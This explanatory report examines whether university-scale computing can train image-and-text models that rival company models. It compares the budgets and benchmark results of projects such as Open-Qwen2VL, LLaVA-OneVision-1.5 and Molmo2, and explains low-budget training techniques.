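# Can academic-scale computing produce competitive multimodal AI models, and what does the answer mean for who controls AI capability?

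## What is academic-scale compute, and what would count as competitive?

A multimodal model is an AI model that handles more than one kind of data. The most common kind takes in images and text and produces text. For example, it can take a photograph of a bus timetable and answer a question about when the last bus leaves on Sunday. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to the strongest of these models and train them in very large data centres. University groups have trained small ones with a few hundred to a few thousand dollars of computing, and some of those match company models of the same size. The significance of that result depends on which parts the groups built themselves and which company models theirs are compared with.

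### The parts of an image-and-text model

Almost nobody builds a multimodal model from scratch. Developers usually join two existing networks with a small new one, then train the combination. *Open-Qwen2VL* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple example of this design.

The model starts with a vision encoder, which turns an image into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). Wang and colleagues used SigLIP, a Google encoder with about 400 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. SigLIP divides the image into a 27-by-27 grid and produces one vector for each of the 729 patches. A language model can't use these vectors directly because its inputs must be vectors that represent tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a projector converts them. In this design, the projector averages neighbouring patches to reduce the number of vectors, then passes each result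 through a two-layer network that maps it into the language model's input space. The language backbone is a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. It processes the converted image vectors and the question as one sequence and generates the answer one token at a time.

The backbone has to process every item in that sequence, so longer sequences take more compute. Wang and colleagues therefore compressed each image into 144 vectors for the first part of training and used the full 729 only for the last part. They also saved compute by keeping the encoder's parameters fixed throughout, though they cite other studies in which training the encoder as well improved the model's performance on image understanding.

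Training runs in stages, though laboratories do not agree on their names. In alignment (unrelated to "AI alignment" in the safety sense), the model learns to predict captions from images, often with only the projector trainable, until the backbone can use the image vectors. Mid-training uses much more data, such as detailed captions, charts and scanned documents, usually with most parameters trainable, and adds much of the model's visual knowledge. Instruction tuning then uses example questions and answers to teach the model to do what a user asks. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this stage at Anthropic with teaching models to solve science problems and write code, among other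 things.

A cheap project can leave some of this out. Wang and colleagues trained in two stages. They first made a single pass over about 29 million image-caption pairs, which they call pre-training, and then did instruction tuning on 10 million examples.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 backbone is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code, and Wang and colleagues further require details of how the developers filtered the data. They classify Meta's Llama-3.2-Vision, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision and Alibaba's Qwen2-VL as open-weight only, since their data and code are closed. A small group can build on a model using just its parameters, but it also needs the data to rebuild the model or check whether test questions leaked into its training.

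Even Open-Qwen2VL is fully open only from the point where the university group took over. Alibaba has not published the backbone's training data, and the group's compute total excludes the compute Alibaba used to train the backbone.

### What a university group can get

"Academic hardware" had no agreed meaning when Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues at Brown University studied it in *$100K or 100 Days* (2024). In April 2024 they asked 50 researchers at 35 institutions what one person could use for one project. The common range was 1 to 8 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI training), typically for days at a time, or for weeks at better-supplied institutions. Cloud computing added little, because 85% of respondents had no budget for it. Of the respondents, 66% rated their institution's cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower.

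Some of the problems respondents reported limit what they can train. Forty-one percent said their cluster could not run one job across several machines, and one respondent said this rules out fitting models much above 7 billion parameters. Others waited two or three days for a GPU, and longer before conference deadlines. Resources varied widely between institutions. An American liberal arts college had four gaming-class GPUs in a desktop computer, while Swiss universities were about to share 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips.

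The survey is small. The Brown group recruited by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic Slack channels, and about 60% of respondents were PhD students. The survey also dates from 2024, although *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (November 2026) still cites it for the state of academic access.

Newer evidence doesn't isolate universities as cleanly. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, surveyed 229 first authors, most of them academics, and extracted GPU counts from papers that leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, and most projects used between one and eight. Papers tend to understate the number. Where the researchers could compare the two, 46% of authors reported more GPUs than their paper did.

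*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) extends the series to 2025 for language research, again with industry and universities together. Among papers that gave a GPU count in 2025, only 11.7% used nine or more. The peak speed of the median paper's largest setup rose almost fourteenfold, from about 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, mainly because researchers moved to newer hardware and because setups of three to eight GPUs became more common. The 2025 figure equals the full speed of four Nvidia A100 chips. The range from the Brown survey therefore still seems to hold, though the GPUs are better.

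Khandelwal and colleagues also tested what such hardware can do. Their main example was Pythia-1B, a text-only language model with a billion parameters, which its developers had trained on 64 GPUs in three days. With default settings, four A100s would need 41 days to repeat the job. Searching through combinations of known efficiency methods cut the estimate to 18 days, or 72 GPU-days compared with the original 192. The group extrapolated the 18 days from a few timed training steps on random data, and they warn that a real run may carry extra overhead.

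A well-supplied group could manage to train Pythia-1B in eighteen days on four A100s. But Pythia-1B is smaller than the backbone in Open-Qwen2VL, and training time rises quickly with model size. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia would take 77 days even on eight A100s. This is the main reason small groups start from a backbone that someone else has trained.

### From GPUs to FLOP

Counts of GPUs and days are awkward to compare across chips, so researchers and lawmakers count training compute in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The conversion is

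FLOP = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak speed × utilisation

where 3,600 turns hours into seconds, peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for operations per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that peak which a real run achieves.

Eight A100s, the top of the academic range, running for 30 days provide 8 × 30 × 24 = 5,760 GPU-hours, or about 20.7 million GPU-seconds. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, so at 40% utilisation the month comes to about 2.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

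Utilisation is the uncertain figure in this estimate. Khandelwal and colleagues found that estimates assuming full utilisation were too optimistic by a factor of six for untuned runs. A group that doesn't tune its runs might therefore get only about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP from the same month, and no group can get more than 6.5 × 10²¹. This range matters when planning a project, but it is small compared with the gap between academic and frontier compute.

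The size of frontier training runs is now disputed, and developers generally keep it secret for competitive reasons. But on 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, some of them much less, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the total includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied there that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

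Other figures are higher. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts leading frontier models at roughly 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). A high figure supports his argument that a proposed legal threshold is too low.

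Even at Anthropic's modest figure of 10²⁶ FLOP, a run would take the eight-GPU machine nearly 39,000 months. Grok 4's run would take about 190,000 months.

### Four tiers of compute

People use "academic" for very different amounts of hardware. The table divides this range into four tiers and applies the conversion to each, using 40% utilisation throughout and counting an H100 as two A100s, roughly the ratio in Khandelwal and colleagues' timings.

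| Tier | Example | FLOP in 30 days | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | 8 A100s | 2.6 × 10²¹ | about 3,200 years |
| Rented or donated cluster | 100 A100s | 3.2 × 10²² | about 250 years |
| National supercomputer | 10,000 H100s | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | about 15 months |
| Frontier company's fleet | one site equal to 700,000 H100s | 4.5 × 10²⁶ | about a week |

The single machine is what the Brown survey describes. An eight-A100 server cost less than $200,000 to own in 2024.

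An academic group usually needs a grant, an industrial partner or donated cloud credits to use a cluster of a hundred GPUs. Khandelwal and colleagues put a five-year cloud reservation for eight A100s at about $650,000, or roughly $1.85 per GPU-hour. At that rate, a hundred A100s cost around $134,000 a month, and short rentals may well cost more per hour. Such a cluster is far out of reach for the 85% of respondents without any cloud budget, even though research done on one can still be published under a university's name.

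National machines are larger still. Switzerland's 10,000 H100s are for all the country's universities, so any one group can expect only a share. Access is also uneven in the United States. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that the most research-intensive universities there used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on national resources from 2014 to 2023. Still, the table suggests that a country could match the training compute of many 2026 frontier models if it gave its whole machine to one project for a year or so, though that would be an expensive allocation decision. Real runs at this scale would also lose time to hardware failures and communication between chips, which the arithmetic leaves out.

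The example for the frontier tier is a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that its computing power equals that of 700,000 H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has since overtaken it as the largest site, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A company's fleet also includes more than one site. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI alone used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Frontier developers use much of their compute to serve customers and run experiments, so the size of the final training run understates their advantage. They can try many recipes at meaningful scale before committing to one, while a group with eight GPUs may get only one attempt.

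### Competitive with what?

"Competitive" can mean matching companies' open-weight models of the same size, the best open-weight models of any size, or the best closed models. University groups that claim to beat a company's model nearly always use the first standard, while concerns about who controls AI are mostly about the last. A low-budget model can meet one of these standards and fall far short of the others.

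Academic-scale computing can produce models that compete with open-weight models of the same size, though not on every benchmark. Open-Qwen2VL, with about 2 billion parameters, beat Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-2B on four benchmarks of general image understanding and visual mathematics, and trailed on two that depend on reading diagrams and text in pictures. This result is useful because small models run on cheap hardware. But this is also the easiest comparison, because it removes the advantage of size, which money buys most directly, and because companies seldom put their best effort into their 2-billion-parameter models.

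Competing is harder without a size limit. The largest open-weight models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and a machine with eight A100s doesn't have the memory to train them in the ordinary way, let alone the time. A group at this level can adapt a mid-sized open-weight model and perhaps beat the leading models on a narrow task, but it can't match them across the board. A group with a hundred-GPU cluster probably can't either. A group using a national machine might, if one project could get enough time on it.

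The best closed models are even further ahead than the best open-weight models, and they keep improving. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October 2026 the best open-weight model scored about the same in cybersecurity as the top closed models from six to seven months earlier. A university group that matched the best open-weight model would still be about half a year behind by that measure. Cybersecurity is a poor stand-in for image understanding, so the lag for multimodal models could be shorter or longer. Whatever the exact lag, a group with one eight-GPU machine cannot compete with the closed frontier in general. It is still unclear how much of the gap such a group can close by building on what larger developers release.

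## What have small budgets produced so far?

The best-documented low-budget models answer questions about images and, more recently, video. Since early 2025, several groups have published such models with enough detail to estimate training costs. The cheapest run took about five days on one machine, while larger projects used a hundred or more GPUs for several days. Most of these models roughly match a company model of the same size, but the margin depends heavily on which comparison model the developers chose, which tests they ran and where they got the comparison model's scores.

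### A model trained on eight GPUs

Open-Qwen2VL, released in April 2025, is the clearest case of a competitive model trained on academic hardware. Wang and colleagues trained it at the University of California, Santa Barbara, on eight A100s that Meta had donated, though three of the five authors worked at ByteDance or Nvidia. The team used 29 million image-text pairs, or about 5 billion tokens, which is 0.36% of the 1.4 trillion that Alibaba used to pre-train Qwen2-VL.

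The number of GPU-hours used for pre-training is uncertain. The abstract by Wang and colleagues on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and papers, gives 442, while a copy of the paper gives 220. The lower figure is probably the later one, because that copy contains a correction the team said it had made after a reader there pointed out a mistake in a table. The reason for the change in hours is unclear.

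Estimating the compute doesn't settle whether the job took 220 or 442 GPU-hours either. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so training a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone on 5 billion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The frozen vision encoder adds roughly 1.7 × 10¹⁹. The eight GPUs would have run at about 25% of their peak speed if the job took 220 GPU-hours and at about 13% if it took 442, and both rates are plausible for a university set-up.

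The discrepancy matters less than it seems because pre-training probably used less compute than instruction tuning. Wang and colleagues report that instruction tuning on 665,000 examples took 48 GPU-hours. At the same rate, the 10 million examples used for the final model would have taken about 720 GPU-hours, more than three times the 220 hours of pre-training. The complete run would total about 940 GPU-hours, or five days on the eight GPUs. At the Brown survey's reserved-cloud price of $1.85 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $1,700, or closer to $2,150 with the higher pre-training figure.

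The table shows the scores after each round of instruction tuning, next to those that Wang and colleagues list for Alibaba's model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Open-Qwen2VL, 665,000 examples | Open-Qwen2VL, 10 million examples | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | general image understanding | 77.3 | 80.9 | 68.8 |
| SEEDBench | general image understanding | 68.7 | 72.5 | 72.0 |
| MMStar | questions that need the image to answer | 41.3 | 49.7 | 46.3 |
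| MathVista | mathematics with figures | 28.6 | 53.1 | 48.0 |
| MMMU | university-level exam questions | 38.0 | 39.8 | 41.1 |
| AI2D | school science diagrams | 56.8 | 66.3 | 72.3 |
| TextVQA | reading text in photographs | 57.0 | 63.3 | 78.8 |
| POPE | not reporting objects that are absent | 80.1 | 84.4 | 87.6 |

With the smaller instruction set, Open-Qwen2VL beat Qwen2-VL-2B only on MMBench. It won on the other three benchmarks after a longer round of instruction tuning, which isn't included in the figures of 220 GPU-hours and 0.36%. Ten million examples with one image each contain about 7.3 billion image tokens, not counting text. Counting both stages, Open-Qwen2VL still trained on only roughly 1% as many tokens as Alibaba used for pre-training.

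Open-Qwen2VL averages 63.8 over the eight tests, and Qwen2-VL-2B averages 64.4. Open-Qwen2VL falls furthest behind in reading text, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a lack of scanned and text-heavy images in their pre-training data. They expect that adding such images would largely fix the problem, but they did not test this.

InternVL2.5-2B-MPO, an open-weight model of similar size, beats Open-Qwen2VL on every test except MMBench. InternVL2.5-2B-MPO was trained on 277 billion tokens, far fewer than Qwen2-VL. The evidence suggests that Open-Qwen2VL roughly matches the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL but falls modestly short of the best model in that class.

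### Models trained on clusters

LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, a family of models from September 2025, is larger and cost about ten times as much. Its developers give a budget of $16,000. Mid-training on 85 million image-text pairs took 3.7 days on 128 A800s (a version of the A100 that Nvidia sold in China), or 128 × 3.7 × 24 = 11,366 GPU-hours. At about $1.41 per GPU-hour, that stage alone would use the whole budget.

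This price is already lower than the Brown group's rate for a five-year reservation, so the stated budget seems to cover only mid-training, and not the instruction tuning on 22 million examples or the short reinforcement learning stage that the developers added later. If an instruction example took as much GPU time as a mid-training one, instruction tuning would add about 2,900 GPU-hours, or $4,100. The figure could well be higher, since an instruction example in Open-Qwen2VL took about nine times as much GPU time as a pre-training pair, partly because its images had a higher resolution.

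A project of this size belongs to the rented-cluster tier. One machine with eight A100s would need about two months to supply the same GPU-hours.

The developers compared their models with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL on 27 benchmarks. Their 8-billion-parameter model beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 18 of them, and their 4-billion-parameter model beat Qwen2.5-VL-3B on all 27. Many of the margins are small. On five of the six visual reasoning scores, the 8B model led by 0.3 to 4.1 points. On the sixth, a version of the exam-style MMMU-Pro test that puts the question inside the picture, it scored 25.2 against 32.8, which reduces its average lead across the six to about a third of a point. The 4B model scored 25.4 on the same test, so the weakness probably comes from the training data or method rather than the model's size.

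Molmo2 cost more again. It was developed by researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Molmo2* that the 8-billion-parameter model took 780 H100-hours of pre-training, 8,100 of instruction tuning and 3,300 of extra training on long videos, or about 12,200 in total. The smaller versions needed only slightly less. If an H100 is twice as fast as an A100 and costs twice as much, the run would cost around $45,000 and would take four months on a machine with eight A100s. Clark and colleagues used up to 128 H100s at once, which puts Molmo2 at the upper end of the rented or donated cluster tier.

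Molmo2 handles both still images and video. On six tests of short videos, it averages 69.9, compared with 65.3 for Qwen3-VL-8B, Alibaba's model of the same size. On seven scores for longer videos, Molmo2 averages 64.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B averages 63.5. Eagle2.5-8B, another open-weight model, does slightly better than Molmo2 on the longer videos. Clark and colleagues attribute this to a lack of open training data for videos over ten minutes and to their own limited compute, which kept them from training extensively on very long inputs.

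Molmo2 is strongest at pointing to objects and events in a video. It scores 38.4 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both wrong and missing points, while Qwen3-VL-8B scores 1.5. Clark and colleagues built the 181-example test themselves and had trained their model on the same kind of data. They tried several prompts and answer formats for the rival models, but none worked well. The result shows that a small laboratory can add an ability that larger developers have neglected, but it is weak evidence of general skill.

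In a separate study, people compared the models' answers to open-ended questions about videos and preferred Molmo2-8B to Qwen3-VL-8B 53% of the time. With about 500 comparisons per pair of models, chance could produce a gap of that size, so the two models are effectively tied.

Clark and colleagues also set out to build Molmo2's new datasets without closed vision-language models, because many open projects train on the outputs of such models and so depend on them. Their annotators described videos aloud, wrote questions and clicked on objects. The datasets still rely partly on a closed model, because Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted answers to some of the questions. The model was given written captions, not the videos, and annotators accepted or revised its drafts.

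A budget that a company calls small can be larger still. In March 2026 Microsoft released Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, an open-weight model. In *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report*, Aneja, Harrison and colleagues (2026) stress that they trained it on only 200 billion multimodal tokens, compared with more than a trillion for Qwen3-VL and Google's Gemma 3. That is still 40 times as many tokens as Open-Qwen2VL used in pre-training, and the model is several times larger. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the run needed at least 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, which would take a machine with eight A100s about seven months.

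Microsoft mainly claims that the model is efficient to run. Its average score on four tests, covering charts, mathematics, exam questions and finding items on a screen, is close to that of models that take at least ten times as long to answer, and higher than that of models of similar speed. Most of its training data came from public datasets, which were corrected and extended with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o4-mini. But Aneja and colleagues also used data from other Microsoft teams and datasets that the company had acquired, which a university group could not easily get.

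### Where the rival's scores come from

A developer comparing its model with a rival can test the rival or copy the scores its maker published. Testing the rival keeps conditions equal, but an outsider may not find the prompts and settings that suit it best. The maker knows them but also has an interest in reporting high scores.

LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 reports that its 8B model beats Qwen2.5-VL 7B on MMMU, ChartQA and DocVQA, but the 8B model trails on all three when compared with the scores Alibaba published for Qwen2.5-VL. On MMMU, the 8B model scored 55.4, while Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 51.3 in the LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 team's own tests and 58.6 in Alibaba's report. On ChartQA, which asks about charts, the 8B model scored 86.5 against Alibaba's published 87.3, and on DocVQA, which uses scanned documents, it scored 95.0 against 95.7.

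Replacing the measured scores with Alibaba's therefore cuts the wins from 18 of 27 to at most 15. Fifteen would still be a small majority, but this count mixes scores from different set-ups and perhaps different subsets of the questions. It is safer to describe the model as about equal to Qwen2.5-VL-7B than as better.

Another reason to discount the smaller model's 27 wins out of 27 is that it has a third more parameters than Qwen2.5-VL-3B and starts from a newer language backbone. To remove that advantage, the developers also trained a version on the same 3-billion-parameter backbone as Alibaba's model. That version won 17 of the 27 comparisons, so the better backbone explains much of the original result. Winning 17 is still a good result for a cheap training recipe.

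To compare Molmo2 with other models, Clark and colleagues used published scores where they could and ran the missing tests themselves. They warn that readers should interpret the comparisons carefully because developers don't always disclose how they tested. For example, AI2D has two versions, one of which covers the labels in its diagrams. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5's 8B model scores 84.2 with the labels covered and 94.1 with them visible. Clark and colleagues list 95.8 for Molmo2-8B and 85.7 for Qwen3-VL-8B, and some or all of that ten-point gap may come from using different versions.

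The choice of tests can also decide which model ranks higher. Over 14 image benchmarks, Molmo2-8B averages 76.3 and Qwen3-VL-8B averages 75.9. Molmo2 leads by 88.5 to 65.0 on one of them, PixMo-Count, a counting test from Ai2's earlier Molmo project. Without that test, Qwen3-VL-8B would be ahead by 76.7 to 75.4. Despite the similar averages, Molmo2 trails badly on tests that need reasoning, with 53.0 against 69.6 on MMMU and 58.9 against 77.2 on MathVista.

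Scores can also be wrong because of simple mistakes. Clark and colleagues found and disclosed a bug in their evaluation of Molmo2, and had to lower some of its scores for pointing at objects in images. A group whose code nobody else can run might never find such an error.

### Newer releases

Companies keep releasing better models, so a low-budget model that matches the current company model of its size may soon be a generation behind. Qwen3-VL-8B, the successor to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, beats LLaVA-OneVision-1.5's 8B model on ChartQA (89.6 to 86.5), DocVQA (96.1 to 95.0) and two counting tests.

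The newest results come from Ai2, which published four projects in the week of 30 November 2026. The first, Olmicro, is a set of five text-only models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, designed for studying how abilities develop during training. *Introducing MolmoWeb 2* describes another of the projects, a family of models that operate websites by looking at the screen. Ai2 trained these models with reinforcement learning, a stage that most low-budget multimodal projects have skipped or kept short.

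The last release of the week is the most relevant to image understanding. *Molmo 3* (Wiggers, 2026) presents a successor to Molmo2 that keeps its general abilities and adds an understanding of three-dimensional space. The model can estimate how far away an object is, tell which way a surface faces and find the same point in photographs from different angles. It comes in versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters. When Ai2 compared models on 13 such abilities, the 8B version beat the much larger Qwen3.8-27B on all 13 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 11, according to 智东西's *8B模型，11项视觉能力超GPT-6 Astra，化身看猫神器* (2026).

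This is a stronger result than Molmo2's, because the rivals are current and one of them is among the best closed models, but it is narrow. Ai2 chose the abilities, ran the tests and created some of the benchmarks, according to passages from its announcement quoted in らぼまる's *Molmo 3、公開 深度・法線予測でGemini 4 Argonを上回る* (2026). Specialised training data can make up for a model's small size in spatial perception, so a lead there does not imply one in reading documents or solving problems.

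Molmo 3 reuses much of Molmo2's training data and takes videos of up to 128 frames, the same limit Clark and colleagues used for most of Molmo2's training. Its budget was therefore probably of the same order as Molmo2's, which would again put it in the cluster tier. According to 智东西, its training code had not yet been released on 4 December, so outsiders could run and adapt the model but not yet repeat the training.

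### Budgets, results and missing costs

The table lists the main projects. The dollar figure for LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 comes from its developers. The figures for Open-Qwen2VL and Molmo2 are estimates based on a rate of $1.85 per A100-hour.

| Model | Compute for the final run | Tier | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Qwen2VL (2B) | about 940 A100-hours, $1,700 | One machine | Qwen2-VL-2B | Ahead on 4 of 8 tests, slightly behind on average |
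| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 (8B) | 11,366 A800-hours for mid-training, $16,000 | Cluster | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Ahead on 18 of 27 in the developers' own runs, at most 15 with Alibaba's scores |
| Molmo2 (8B) | about 12,200 H100-hours, $45,000 | Cluster | Qwen3-VL-8B | Ahead on short videos, about level on images, well behind on reasoning |
| Phi-4-reasoning-vision (15B) | at least 1.8 × 10²² FLOP | Cluster, at a company | Slower models trained on far more data | Close on a four-test average, and cheaper to run |
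| Molmo 3 (8B) | probably similar to Molmo2 | Cluster | Qwen3.8-27B | Ahead on all 13 spatial abilities that Ai2 tested |

All these figures cover only the run that produced the final model. Developers usually leave out failed runs, experiments with other recipes and data preparation, and they seldom publish enough to estimate how much these would add. Open-Qwen2VL is a partial exception.

Wang and colleagues tried four mixtures of training data and kept the best. If compute rises in proportion to the number of image-text pairs, pre-training the three rejected mixtures took about 660 GPU-hours, and instruction tuning took another 144. They also used a model about the same size as Open-Qwen2VL to score the quality of roughly 100 million pairs. Scoring a pair takes about a third as much compute as training on it, but they scored three and a half times as many pairs as they trained on, so this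 step alone may have needed as much compute as all of pre-training.

Together these items bring Open-Qwen2VL's total to around 2,000 GPU-hours, or $3,700. That is nine times the 220 hours in the abstract, and it still excludes debugging and any crashed runs. The abstract's figure therefore greatly understates the project's cost, but a university group could still afford the total, which amounts to only ten or eleven days on the same eight GPUs.

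The hidden costs of the larger projects are harder to estimate. To keep their experiments affordable, Clark and colleagues tested design choices on 4-billion-parameter models trained on parts of the data. Aneja and colleagues trained a 5-billion-parameter test model on 10 million image-text pairs to compare ways of handling high-resolution images. Neither project's headline figure includes these runs.

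Molmo2's annotators may have cost more than its GPUs. They answered over 650,000 requests to point at something in a video. If each took one minute, that dataset alone needed nearly 11,000 hours of work, which at $10 an hour would cost more than twice the estimated $45,000 for compute. Annotators also recorded detailed descriptions of more than 100,000 videos. Ai2 has since released the data for free, so other groups can use it without paying for that work. But a group that wants to teach a model something for which nobody has released data would have to pay for annotators as well as GPUs.

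## Which training techniques make a small budget go far?

A small group can save compute by training on fewer examples, turning each image into fewer tokens, keeping some parameters fixed or wasting less GPU time. Most low-budget projects combine several of these. Published experiments measure the benefits and drawbacks of some of these techniques, but many use only one run per setting, so differences of less than a point mean little.

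### Choosing the training data

Many image-text pairs on the web are useless for training. The caption may be an advertisement or a file name, or it may describe something outside the picture. A bad pair takes as much computation to process as a good one, so developers try to remove the bad ones before training.

The usual filter measures how well an image matches its caption. It uses a model such as OpenAI's CLIP, whose image and text encoders have learned to give matching pairs similar vectors. The filter drops pairs when the cosine of the angle between their vectors is below a threshold, which was 0.3 for the public LAION-400M collection. Data Filtering Networks (DFN) refines the idea with an encoder built for filtering. Its developers released a list of the best 15% of the 128 million pairs in DataComp-Medium.

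Similarity is a poor guide to whether a caption is detailed or well written, so Wang and colleagues added MLM-Filter, a small multimodal model that scores each pair out of 100. They kept pairs that scored at least 85 for "semantic understanding", one of four qualities the filter can score. This added about 5 million pairs that DFN had not chosen. They then trained Open-Qwen2VL on four mixtures, all including the same 8.5 million pairs from older caption collections.

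| Data added to the 8.5 million pairs | Total pairs | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DataComp, filtered by DFN | 23.5 million | 55.3 |
| LAION, filtered by CLIP | 23.5 million | 55.4 |
| Both of these | 38.5 million | 55.5 |
| DataComp, filtered by DFN and MLM-Filter | 28.4 million | 56.0 |

The best mixture had 26% fewer pairs than the largest one. Wang and colleagues suspect that DFN and CLIP select similar pairs, so combining them adds little, while MLM-Filter selects different ones. But the gain is small and uneven. The best mixture scored 1.7 points higher than the DFN mixture on MMBench and 0.9 lower on MMMU. Grading roughly 100 million pairs also probably took about as much compute as pre-training, which is hard to justify for a single project. It makes more sense when the results are shared, and the group has released the selected pairs, so others can use them without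 repeating the work.

Filtering removes bad pairs, but the remaining ones may still be too similar to each other. Web collections contain huge numbers of pictures of a few common things. The team behind *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) corrected for this with concept balancing, which has four steps:

1. A pretrained model, MetaCLIP, turns every image into a vector. It does the same for a list of 500,000 concepts, which are words and short phrases.
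2. The software assigns each image the few concepts whose vectors are closest to its own.
3. It counts how often each concept occurs, gives each image a weight based on the inverse of its concepts' frequencies, and samples images according to those weights.
4. Another model writes new captions in English and Chinese for the chosen images, and a final check removes duplicates and overlong captions.

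Suppose a collection contains a million images of dogs and a thousand of astrolabes, with only one concept per image. Each dog image gets a weight of one in a million and each astrolabe image one in a thousand, so the sampler is 1,000 times as likely to pick a given astrolabe image as a given dog image. Dogs and astrolabes then make up equal shares of the sample, as far as the supply of astrolabes allows. The method doesn't use the original captions, so it also works on collections with poor captions or none. The team used it to assemble 85 million pairs.

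Equal shares are a compromise, because different tasks need different images. In *MixAtlas*, Wen, Salekin and colleagues (2026) sorted images into ten groups and trained small models on many mixtures of them. The share of charts and infographics had a rank correlation of 0.95 with scores on ChartQA, but MMMU scores rose with the shares of landscapes, fashion and art. A team that mainly wants its model to read documents should therefore oversample documents.

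### Packing short samples together

GPUs process training samples in batches, and every sample in a batch must have the same length. The simplest solution fills shorter samples with meaningless padding tokens, but the GPU spends as much time on each padding token as on a real one. Sequence packing instead joins several samples into one sequence of nearly the maximum length.

Wang and colleagues used first-fit decreasing, which sorts the samples from longest to shortest and puts each one into the first sequence with enough room, starting a new sequence if none has room. The table shows this method applied to seven samples with Open-Qwen2VL's limit of 4,096 tokens.

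| Sample length | Goes into | Room left in that sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2,900 | A (new) | 1,196 |
| 2,300 | B (new) | 1,796 |
| 1,700 | B, since A is too full | 96 |
| 1,500 | C (new) | 2,596 |
| 1,100 | A | 96 |
| 800 | C | 1,796 |
| 600 | C | 1,196 |

The seven samples contain 10,900 tokens and fit into three sequences with 12,288 positions in total, so 89% of the positions hold real data. Padding every sample to the length of the longest would take 7 × 2,900 = 20,300 positions, and only 54% would hold real data. Packing cuts the number of positions by 39%.

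Real caption pairs are much shorter, averaging about 176 tokens in Open-Qwen2VL's pre-training data, so around 23 fit into one sequence. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 reports that packing its 85 million samples before training compressed them by up to 11 times, which would leave as few as about 7.7 million sequences. The reduction in compute is smaller than that, because a sensible run without packing would group samples of similar length and add much less padding than the worst case. Its size depends on how much the lengths vary.

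Packing also puts several unrelated images into one sequence, which Wang and colleagues suggest helps a model learn from examples in its prompt. Before instruction tuning, their model's score on the question-answering test VQA-v2 rose from 40.2 to 51.8 when the prompt included eight solved examples, but its TextVQA score rose by only 0.2. They did not test a model trained without packing, so the improvement may have another cause.

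Instruction tuning did not use packing. This is probably one reason each instruction example took about nine times as much GPU time as a pre-training pair, even though its image had only five times as many tokens.

### Using fewer tokens per image

Most of the tokens in an image-caption pair come from the image, so Open-Qwen2VL averaged each image's 729 vectors down to 144 during pre-training. The averaging has no parameters, and the rest of the projector handles each vector separately. The group could therefore turn the averaging off for instruction tuning without adding new parts.

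The table gives the estimated compute for one pair, in trillions of operations, assuming a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone, a fixed 400-million-parameter encoder and a 32-token caption.

| | 144 image tokens | 729 image tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Backbone, image | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| Backbone, caption | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.2 | 7.4 |

The backbone does a fifth as much computation on the image, but total computation falls only by a factor of 3.4 because the encoder still processes the whole image. At the same hardware speed, pre-training with all 729 tokens would have taken about 750 GPU-hours instead of 220. The other techniques saved Open-Qwen2VL much less, with the possible exception of packing.

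Averaging blurs fine detail. Wang and colleagues state that low resolution in pre-training does no harm once instruction tuning restores the full grid, but they report no run that used 729 tokens throughout. Gaps in the training data are one reason their model reads text poorly, and the blurring could be another. They also shrank every image to 512 pixels on its shorter side to save disk space.

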